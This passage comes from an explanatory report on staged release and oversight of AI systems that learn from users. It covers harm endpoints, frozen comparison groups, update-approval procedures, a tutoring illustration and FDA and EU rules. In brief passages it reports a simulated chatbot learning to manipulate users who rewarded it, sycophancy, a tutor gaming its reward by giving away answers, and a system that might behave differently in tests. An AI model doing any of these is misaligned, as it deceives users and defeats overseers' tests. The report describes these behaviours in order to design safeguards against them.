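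The researchers therefore listed several plausible orderings of the 20 regimens and planned to update the probability of each as results came in. They also set limits on increases. An increase may involve only one of the three scales at a time and may at most double the dose of M1774. If anyone in the latest group of patients has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next group can't get a higher dose of either drug. A safety committee can overrule the model.

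An AI developer could copy most of this by raising only one scale at each stage, and raising none after an unexpected harm. A developer who doubled the number of users and added a payment tool in the same week wouldn't know which change had caused a rise in complaints. Limiting each increase to a doubling would be slow for user numbers, since going from 1,000 users to ten million takes 14 doublings but only four tenfold steps.

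Even when developers raise only one scale at a time, they need to test the whole combination that users will get, as OpenAI learned from its GPT-4o update.

### Harm can jump, or even fall

Even if only the number of users changes, harm may not rise steadily. Adding users to a system that doesn't learn from them leaves each person's risk about the same, so total harm grows in proportion. If the system does learn from its users, their number also affects what it learns. Feedback from a few people is noisy, so the risk to each person might fall as the group grows. But a larger group is also more likely to include people whose feedback teaches the system something harmful.

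In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to manipulate the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so. At that rate, a release to 50 people would have a 36% chance of including no such users, while a release to 5,000 would include about 100. The manipulation might therefore not appear until the second stage.

Faster updates allow more drift, but they also let a developer correct a fault sooner. Risk tends to jump when a system gains a new permission. A coding agent that can only read a database can't delete it, however badly it behaves. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that identifies anatomy during gallbladder surgery, recommends stronger evidence the closer the software's output comes to an irreversible surgical action. By the same reasoning, a developer should demand more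 evidence before giving an agent permission to delete files than before adding another thousand users.

A user's vulnerability may be the closest equivalent to a drug's dose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement or take over personal decisions. These conversations were generally more common when users showed stronger signs of vulnerability, dependence or attachment.

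The effects of continued learning are the hardest to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that learning may be chaotic, and that users' reactions might reinforce a bad pattern, which could then persist after its original cause has gone. They suggest stopping a system from accumulating more experience than its monitors can reliably forecast. A stage therefore needs a limit on learning, such as ten updates, as well as on the number of users.

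### What goes into a stage?

Software companies already release new versions to a few users first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on changes to language models' instructions, recommends starting with 5 to 10% of traffic and watching response times, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. This is a sensible way to catch a crash, but if a chatbot had ten million conversations a day, the new version would handle 500,000 to two million of them in that time. A harm that affected one in 1,000 of those conversations would occur 500 to 2,000 times, and user feedback might not reveal it.

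A stage for a learning system would need seven parts:

1. evidence that the developer must have before the stage starts
2. a cap on exposure, in people, permissions, updates and weeks
3. harm endpoints, measured separately from the reward signal
4. a comparison group that uses a frozen system
5. a stopping rule
6. a rollback that the developer has already tried out
7. a rule for which changes send the system back to an earlier stage.

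The evidence required to enter a new stage should concern whatever that stage will expand. For example, good results among 5,000 adults are weak evidence about teenagers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, suggests stricter requirements for tools that can do a lot of damage and looser ones for assistants that only read, since strict requirements also delay useful improvements.

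A cap on exposure works better as a number of people or conversations than as a percentage of traffic. Li and colleagues suggest saving part of a release's loss budget for later stages if developers expect to modify the product during the release, as they always do when it learns from feedback. A company can also limit exposure by choosing where to try a change. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes trying new ways of working in new, little-used support tasks before extending them to busy ones. LinkedIn's system improves through changes to its prompts and search settings, not its weights, so engineers can easily restore an earlier version.

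#### Harm endpoints and the comparison group

Harm endpoints have to be separate from the reward signal because users may like what harms them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. They found severe distortion of beliefs in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

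Ratings were much lower than average when users had acted on the chatbot's words and showed signs of regret, for instance after sending a message it had written for them. But ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't realised the beliefs were false. Waiting for users to regret a conversation would therefore miss some of the harm.

These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The software that classified the conversations also made mistakes. Even so, a developer who trained on such ratings would risk rewarding the behaviour that the harm endpoints are meant to detect.

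A comparison group on a frozen system helps separate the effects of learning from those of everything else that changes. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the worrying conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was newer models, different users or people becoming more willing to confide in a chatbot. If a random group of users had stayed on the 2024 model, the difference between the groups would have shown how much the newer models contributed.

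Each update should be compared with the current version as well as the frozen one. Feng and colleagues describe a policy that compares each update only with the first approved version. If learning had raised a system's accuracy from 60% to 75%, a later update that lowered it to 62% would pass under this policy, although users would lose most of the improvement.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that a new version may have learned from a disturbance that is still going on when the developer tests that version. An AI tutor that learned from students panicking in exam week might do well that week and badly afterwards. The comparison therefore needs to last longer than the conditions that prompted the update.

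#### Stopping and going back

A stopping rule needs a threshold and someone with the authority to act on it. It should also specify whether to halt the learning or withdraw the current version. Halting the learning may be enough if a harm is growing slowly, but a version that is already dangerous must be withdrawn. For some harms, such as encouraging suicide, one confirmed case should meet the threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues also propose circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when monitors can no longer predict how the system will develop, so the developer doesn't have to wait for harm before acting.

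Developers should practise rolling back to an earlier version of the system before they need to. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to training systems through rewards, recommends full deployment only after engineers have tested both rollback and monitoring. Restoring the old weights may not be enough if the system has also changed its stored memory or the format of its records.

The rule for going back should depend on which evidence a change has made out of date. It might look like this:

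| Change | Where the system goes |
|---|---|
| New reward signal or training method | Back to simulation, since earlier runs tested a different procedure |
| New permission, such as sending emails | Back to human approval of each use |
| New group of users, such as children | Back to a small stage with that group |
| Drift beyond the limit | Back to a frozen version until the new one passes the tests |
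| Fault in the monitor that counts harm | Back to the last gate that relied on that monitor |

Fixing an obvious bug needn't send a system back to the first stage, though the fixed version still needs testing. Developers will be tempted to call large changes small, so they should categorize changes before they see any results.

### A procedure for approving updates

In November 2026, Lonkar proposed a detailed procedure for AI agents that change their own prompts, memory, tools or ways of working. It could extend to changes in weights, with added controls on matters such as the source of the training data. Each proposed change goes through up to four states:

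1. **Candidate.** The developer freezes the changed system.
2. **Audit-passed.** The frozen system has passed tests on fresh cases that played no part in creating it.
3. **Canary.** It runs with limits on traffic, permissions or workload.
4. **Committed.** It has met the criteria set for the canary and becomes the current system.

To pass the audit, a candidate must be meaningfully better than the current system on at least one chosen objective. It must be no more than slightly worse than a fixed reference version on each ability the developer wants to protect. It must also follow rules on matters such as data access and human approval, and no score can make up for breaking them. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer keeps the current system.

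The candidate must not change during the canary release. Otherwise, the developer would be watching a different system from the one that passed the audit. If the system has to keep learning, Lonkar would treat each resulting version as a new candidate or require a separate justification for letting it learn. In practice, the procedure turns continuous learning into a series of frozen releases.

The fixed reference prevents a slow decline but eventually goes out of date. The developer must then test a new reference against the old one, and the permitted losses add up. If a candidate may be two points worse than its reference, and each of four replacement references may be one point worse than the last, the system could end up six points below where it started, but the developer at least knows that limit.

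Lonkar supports the procedure with proofs and simulations but has not tried it on a real agent. In the simulations, checking the automatic evaluator against a more reliable one blocked the harmful updates. But even when the automatic evaluator was accurate, the procedure rejected nearly half of the good updates with 5,000 cases in each sample, while a rule without the check accepted them all.

The check also failed when it used unrepresentative cases. In one simulation, the automatic evaluator scored updates 0.25 too high in the audit but only 0.05 too high in the sample used to check it. All 3,000 simulated campaigns accepted at least one harmful update. A tutoring company could make this mistake by checking its evaluator on textbook exercises and then using it to judge rambling conversations.

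The procedure can need a lot of data. In Lonkar's planning example, the first update takes about 85,000 cases for each measure and the hundredth takes about 232,000. About 68,000 of the first update's cases go to checking the evaluator, which would take a person more than 1,100 hours at one minute per case. A company that retrains its system every few months might manage this, but one that updates every five hours would reach its hundredth update in three weeks.

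Lonkar warns that rollback restores a system's configuration but can't undo what the system has done to the outside world. If an agent has paid an invoice twice, restoring yesterday's version doesn't return the money. The developer can plan some repairs, such as asking for a refund, and should identify irreversible actions before the canary starts. An agent that can take such actions may need human approval for each one, or a period in shadow mode, when it only records what it would have done. Limiting traffic may be enough for a program that just summarises documents.

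### An illustration: a tutor that learns

Suppose a company makes a chatbot that teaches maths to adults who are retaking school exams. The limits below are invented, but research on real tutors suggests what to measure.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial by Google and the education company Eedi with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. Human tutors checked each of the AI tutor's messages before a pupil saw it. The 3,617 drafts included five factual errors and no harmful messages. After a session with the supervised AI, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The trial was small, so the true difference could be anything from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 12.4.

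Other tutors have seemed to help students while harming their learning. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice, but once they lost access to it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. Students given a version with safeguards did 127% better during practice and mostly avoided the later loss.

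The company rewards the tutor when learners solve the current exercise after getting help, so the tutor could increase its reward by giving away answers. One harm endpoint is therefore learners' score, out of 100, on questions they answer without help at the start of the next topic. The other is serious messages, meaning those that abuse a learner, encourage self-harm or ask for private details.

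Every version has to pass a standard test before learners use it unsupervised. A version passes if the company's automatic grader finds at most one serious message in 6,000 test conversations. The grader must also catch at least 80% of the serious messages that staff plant. If a version passes, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of its conversations contain a serious message.

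| Stage | Limit on exposure | Gate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Updates computed but not served | 300 adults for 8 weeks; human tutors approve every message | No serious message in 300 conversations; starting version passes the standard test; none of 60 simulated training runs produces a version that fails |
| 2. Frozen release | 5,000 adults for 12 weeks | At most one serious conversation in 5,000; unaided score no more than 2 points below that of 1,000 adults who get written hints |
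| 3. Checked weekly updates | 400 consenting adults for 10 weeks, plus 400 on the frozen tutor | Every version served has passed the standard test; unaided score no more than 5 points below the frozen group's |
| 4. Daily updates within a drift limit | 2,000 consenting adults for 12 weeks, plus 2,000 on the frozen tutor | Drift stayed within its limit; unaided score no more than 2 points below the frozen group's |

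A confirmed serious message stops learning at any stage. Learning also stops if the unaided score is more than 8 points below the frozen group's halfway through stage 3.

In stage 1, the company uses feedback from the supervised sessions to compute weekly updates and tests the resulting versions without releasing them to learners. These tests check that the software works and that the updates don't do obvious damage. They can't show how learners would respond to the new versions, so the company also runs the whole learning procedure 60 times with simulated learners. If none of those runs goes wrong, the company can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of such runs would.

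**Stage 2.** Staff read one randomly chosen conversation from each of the 5,000 learners. Passing again puts the rate of serious conversations below 0.1%. A tutor with a true rate of 0.02% would still fail about a quarter of the time, so the company might read more conversations and allow a few more serious ones. Once the tutor passes, the company can offer the frozen version more widely. The public then has a useful product, and the later stages delay only the learning.

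**Stage 3.** Learning from users adds a new risk, so the company cuts the number of people using the new version from 5,000 to 400. It randomly assigns 800 volunteers, half to the learning tutor and half to the frozen one. If the standard deviation of unaided scores is 20 points, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 2.3 points. The learning group could therefore score up to 2.7 points lower and still pass. A 17% fall from a score of 60 is about 10 points, so a version that caused one would fail. Each of the ten weekly tests could also pass a bad version by chance, so a stricter plan would use larger tests as the weeks went on.

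A group of 400 learners may provide too little feedback to learn from. If they exchange 12,000 messages a week with the tutor and rate them as rarely as people sent hearts to Meta's chatbot, the company would get about 12 ratings a week. The company could learn from exercise results, which are more plentiful. It could also limit learning to a small decision, such as when to offer a hint. Oralytics used data from only 79 people to learn when to send prompts.

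Another option is to collect feedback from consenting users of the frozen tutor and serve the resulting updates only to the 400. More people could then teach the system than are exposed to what it learns, although some training methods work poorly with feedback on an older version's replies. If the tutor can improve only by serving new versions to millions of people, small stages can't show whether learning is worthwhile.

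Volunteers for an experimental tutor may also be more confident than the public and better at spotting its mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one interaction in 300. If one learner in 300 were that vulnerable, a random group of 400 would have a 26% chance of including none, and a group of volunteers might have an even higher chance. Results from confident volunteers may not apply to vulnerable learners, so the company could recruit additional vulnerable adults and supervise their sessions closely, or keep vulnerable learners on the frozen tutor.

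**Stage 4.** Daily updates leave less time for testing, so the company also limits drift. It gives the current version 10,000 test conversations and sorts the replies into categories, such as a hint, a full solution or a serious message. It compares them with the replies from the last version that passed the standard test, and halts learning if more than 25 have changed category. Allowing for sampling error, this keeps the true share of changes below about 0.4%. Even if every change turned a harmless reply into a serious message, the rate of serious messages would stay below about 0.5% (0.1% + 0.4%), provided that real conversations resemble the test ones.

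In that worst case, 2,000 learners who each had three conversations a week would have about 30 serious ones between them. The drift limit is too loose to protect learners on its own, so the first confirmed serious message also halts the system's learning.

Some harms would still not appear in a small release. A fault that affects one learner in 10,000 has only an 18% chance of affecting anyone in a group of 2,000. A small release also can't show what happens when half a country's learners pick up the same bad habit, or when the tutor becomes popular enough to attract attackers. Larger stages would help find the rare fault. For the other problems, the company could permanently keep a frozen comparison group and be ready to reduce the number of users again.

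A fixed release test can also become less reliable as the system learns. If the company keeps choosing versions that do well on the same questions, it may end up with a tutor that prepares people for those questions and little else. This can happen even if the questions never enter the training data. Lonkar proposes using separate data to develop candidates, compare them and conduct the final audit, and no longer treating audit cases as fresh once their results have influenced a candidate. The tutoring company could write new questions each term and keep them from the engineers who train the tutor. Staff should also keep reading real conversations, because the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a system might learn to behave differently in tests.

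Suppose that halfway through stage 3, the learning group's unaided score is 9 points below the frozen group's. The company halts learning, moves everyone to the frozen tutor and finds that recent versions have been giving away answers. An obvious remedy is to add the unaided score to the reward signal. Because this changes the reward signal, the tutor would go back to stage 1 for another 60 simulated runs. The company would also need a new harm endpoint, such as learners' marks in the real exam months later, because the unaided score would no longer be separate from the reward.

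## Who would decide on each step, and what do present rules require?

The company that makes the maths tutor sets its own harm limits, runs its own tests and decides whether the tutor has passed. A drug company has to share these decisions. The organisation responsible for a trial, called the sponsor, must satisfy an ethics committee and a regulator before the trial starts, and large trials usually also have an independent monitoring board.

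### Who can stop a drug trial?

An ethics committee, which US rules call an institutional review board, reviews the study plan before anyone takes part. It has at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can demand changes, refuse the study or suspend it later. It can refuse a study whose risks are unreasonable, even if volunteers would accept them.

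A data monitoring board is a small group of doctors and statisticians who examine a trial's results while it is running. They can see how patients on each treatment are doing, which the sponsor and the treating doctors normally can't. In the AZT trial, the board recommended ending enrolment and offering AZT to the women on placebo. The sponsor usually makes the final decision, but if it ignored a safety warning, it would have to justify that to the ethics committee and the regulator.

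Drug regulators can intervene at every stage. A US sponsor must wait 30 days after submitting its plans before starting a drug's first trial in humans, and the FDA can block the trial during that time. It can also halt a trial in progress or refuse to approve the drug after the trials.

Consent lets the people at risk decide for themselves whether to take part. Researchers must tell them that the treatment is experimental, describe the foreseeable risks and the alternatives, and let them leave at any time. Doctors have not always sought consent from everyone in a trial. In the Boston ECMO trial, they asked only the parents of infants assigned to ECMO, because the other infants were getting the usual treatment.

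| In a drug trial | What they can do | Nearest counterpart when a company updates an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Refuse or suspend the study | An internal review, if the company has one |
| Monitoring board | See results for each group and recommend stopping | The company's own safety staff |
| Regulator | Block or halt the trial, or refuse approval | A regulator for medical devices, but rarely for other products |
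| Participant | Refuse or leave | Stop using the product, or opt out if the company allows it |

### What do AI companies do instead?

Users of a learning system could consent to two things, teaching the system and receiving versions that have only just learned. Someone who accepts a product's terms of service may have agreed to teach the system without knowing about the new versions. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a project supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes how companies try out new versions on randomly chosen users or selected business customers. Some companies ask users to opt in first. Opting in is a practical form of consent, but it doesn't cover people who are affected without using the product, such as job applicants ranked by an employer's software.

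The leading labs have written their own rules on when to test a model again, mainly for catastrophic risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) or six months' worth of later improvements. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for new tests after a sixfold increase or three months of further training. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers updates to existing models if they could plausibly reach a new danger threshold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their policies.

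Triggers like these suit models that change in large steps. A model updated every five hours would go through about 440 versions in three months and 880 in six. The triggers would also miss a problem like sycophancy, because a chatbot can become more flattering without becoming more capable.

Company insiders also decide what to do about the results. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a staff group advises the company's leaders, who decide, and a board committee oversees them. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test some models before release, but the institute has no power to block them.

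### Plans for changing medical devices

Medical devices are the main exception. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device would normally have to apply to the FDA again. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it can instead ask the agency to approve a range of future changes along with the device. The plan has three parts:

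1. the changes the manufacturer intends to make
2. how it will develop, test and release them
3. an assessment of their likely effects.

Suppose a program looks for skin cancer in photographs. Its plan might allow retraining every three months on new photographs from the same kind of camera. Each new version would have to find at least 92% of the cancers in a fresh test set, and do no worse than the previous version for patients with dark skin. The manufacturer could release any version that passed without asking the FDA again. But if it wanted to use the program on children, whom the plan didn't mention, it would probably need a new application. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs one, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

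The FDA approves the procedure and its limits, and the manufacturer then judges each version. This works well if the procedure includes the right tests. If it doesn't include tests on patients with dark skin, a version that misses their cancers could pass even though the manufacturer followed the rules.

The law firm Ropes & Gray suggests in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) that such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve, though its summary covers an earlier version of the guidance. But FDA officials Tazbaz and Nicol warn in *A Lifecycle Management Approach toward Delivering Safe, Effective AI-enabled Health Care* that AI that keeps adapting during patient care could worsen biases and harm patients, and they recommend managing it from design to retirement.

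The idea is spreading to other countries. An international forum of device regulators has published its own guidance on these plans for software, according to the insurer Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The rules for medical devices built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess these devices before release and monitor them afterwards. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the financial year that began in October.

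A coding assistant or a maths tutor isn't a medical device, so none of this applies to it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act extends the idea of planned changes beyond medicine. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems. These include AI in some regulated products, including many medical devices, and systems used for certain purposes in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. The provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and repeat it after any "substantial modification".

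According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the first assessment must have covered the change. Under *Annex IV*, the provider must describe the planned changes in detail, explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements, and include signed and dated test reports.

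*Article 15* deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect what it learns from later. For example, a hiring tool might rank some good candidates too low, so that managers never interview them and the tool never receives the data that would correct the error. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The rule might also apply to a high-risk system that flatters its users and then learns from their approving ratings, although the article doesn't mention flattery.

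It is often unclear which changes count as planned. CERRE gives the example of an employer that regularly retrains a hiring tool on the last 12 months of applications, which might slightly change the tool's accuracy for different demographic groups. CERRE also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which affects how often they need another. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

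For most of the listed purposes, the provider does its own assessment. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need an outside assessor, and the Commission can extend that requirement to the other areas. A company that made a high-risk hiring tool could therefore write the plan for its changes, test them and declare that they met the requirements, though authorities could still investigate afterwards.

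These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also amended Article 43, but the text on the Commission's page doesn't yet include the amendments, according to a notice there.

Most systems on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could release a learning system in 2027 and argue that what the system learned later was not a change of design. Technical standards are late too. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems has been published.

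General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the high-risk rules, and CERRE notes that they have no initial assessment to compare later changes with. Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission presents a code of practice as a way to comply with them. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models should update their safety reports when further training materially changes what a model can do.

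### What happens when users change the system?

Laws that regulate a model as a finished product may miss how it changes after release. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models need the most scrutiny. That figure would become a poorer guide if a model could gain dangerous abilities from its users. SB 53, as passed in 2025, does require developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a substantially modified version, but it leaves each large developer to explain how it decides which changes are substantial.

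Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company then adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent has caused the change, perhaps without understanding it, and the developer, which understood the risk, no longer controls the model.

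Under EU law, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. But this rule fits deliberate changes better than changes that come from ordinary use.

Responsibility is easier to assign when all users share one set of weights that the company updates itself. Cursor chooses the reward signal for its models, runs the updates and can stop them, so it is the obvious party to hold responsible even though users supply the feedback. Separate weights for each user would make responsibility harder to assign and might require regulators to monitor individual copies, which Wilf-Townsend warns could invade users' privacy.

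### Should outsiders have to approve updates?

Commercial pressure is a strong reason to involve outsiders. The people who decide whether an update is safe often work for the company that gains from releasing it, which may have spent months preparing it. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite testers' unease. An outside reviewer might have made the same decision, but would have had less to lose by waiting.

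Another reason is that users haven't consented, and the people harmed may not be users at all. If a coding assistant learns to write insecure code, it may harm customers of a shop whose website was built with it, and those customers can't protect themselves by choosing a different assistant.

The first argument against outside approval is that delay can do harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly judged rules could keep useful tools from patients, discourage investment and give foreign competitors the lead. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to follow the rules, including AI developers, but the harms it describes are real. If an update helped doctors find more cancers, every week of review would leave some patients undiagnosed. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026)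 that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly just gave more time.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how long a bad update would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose a share q of updates are harmful and reviewers catch a share c of those. Without a review, a harmful update stays in use for T days and does H units of harm a day. A good update brings B units of benefit a day compared with the version already in use, and the review takes D days. The review does more good than harm if

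q × c × T × H > (1 − q) × D × B.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of updates are harmful and a 30-day review catches half of them. If users would notice a harmful update within three days, the review is worthwhile only if a harmful update does more than about 980 times as much harm each day as a good one does good. If the harm would go unnoticed for 180 days, that threshold falls to about 16 times. A one-day check that caught only a quarter of harmful updates would have a threshold of about 65 times if users noticed the harm within three days, so it could be worthwhile when the longer review wasn't.

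Long reviews therefore make the most sense for harms that are slow, hidden or irreversible, and quick checks for harms that users would soon notice. The formula puts harm and benefit on one scale, which is hard to do for a harm such as suicide. It also assumes that a harmful update stops doing damage once the company withdraws it.

Competition somewhat weakens the case for strict rules. A company that waits voluntarily may lose customers to one that doesn't. A legal requirement avoids this among companies selling in the same market, because they all have to wait. A foreign rival could still learn faster elsewhere, but a company can keep selling its frozen version while it waits.

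Even so, outsiders couldn't review every update from a company that releases several a day.

### Approving the procedure in advance

Outsiders could instead approve the update procedure and its limits, as the FDA does for medical devices, and leave routine updates to the company. The decisions might be divided like this:

| Decision | How often | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Release an update that stays within the approved limits | Every few hours to every few months | The company, using tests and thresholds set in advance |
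| Halt learning | Whenever necessary | The company or an independent monitoring board, without needing the other's agreement |
| Move to a larger stage | Every few months | The company, with the board's agreement |
| Add a reward signal, a permission or a vulnerable group of users | Occasionally | A regulator or an approved outside assessor |

A monitoring board for an AI product would need to see the harm endpoints for the learning and frozen groups without waiting for the company to summarise them. Most trial boards can only recommend a halt, but this one should have the power to halt the learning, because a system can change many times while a company considers a recommendation. The company could pay the members, as sponsors do in drug trials, provided it couldn't dismiss them for using that power.

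Under this arrangement, the GPT-4o update would have gone to an outside assessor, because OpenAI had added users' ratings as a reward signal. The assessor might have asked how the company would detect flattery, which none of its formal tests measured. But an assessor who didn't think of flattery would probably have approved the update.

A plan also needs specific limits, because one to "improve helpfulness using customer feedback" would permit almost anything. A more useful plan would specify the reward signal, the data, the largest permitted drift and the harms that would stop the learning. It would also expire, because users and their needs change. Companies have a reason to ask for broad plans, so regulators would need enough technical staff to recognise them.

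Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one program estimates patients' risk before surgery and a second uses those estimates to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients and stays within its approved plan. But the second program was tested with the old estimates, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. The first program's plan would need to identify who relies on its output and require the manufacturer to warn them before an update.

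Regulators would also have to check that companies followed their plans. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that companies keep detailed logs of what a system has learned from its users and give auditors continuing access to the system's weights and training data. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office can inspect the companies it supervises. If a company refuses, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does so. Inspectors could compare each update in the log with the limits the company had accepted in a plan approved in advance.
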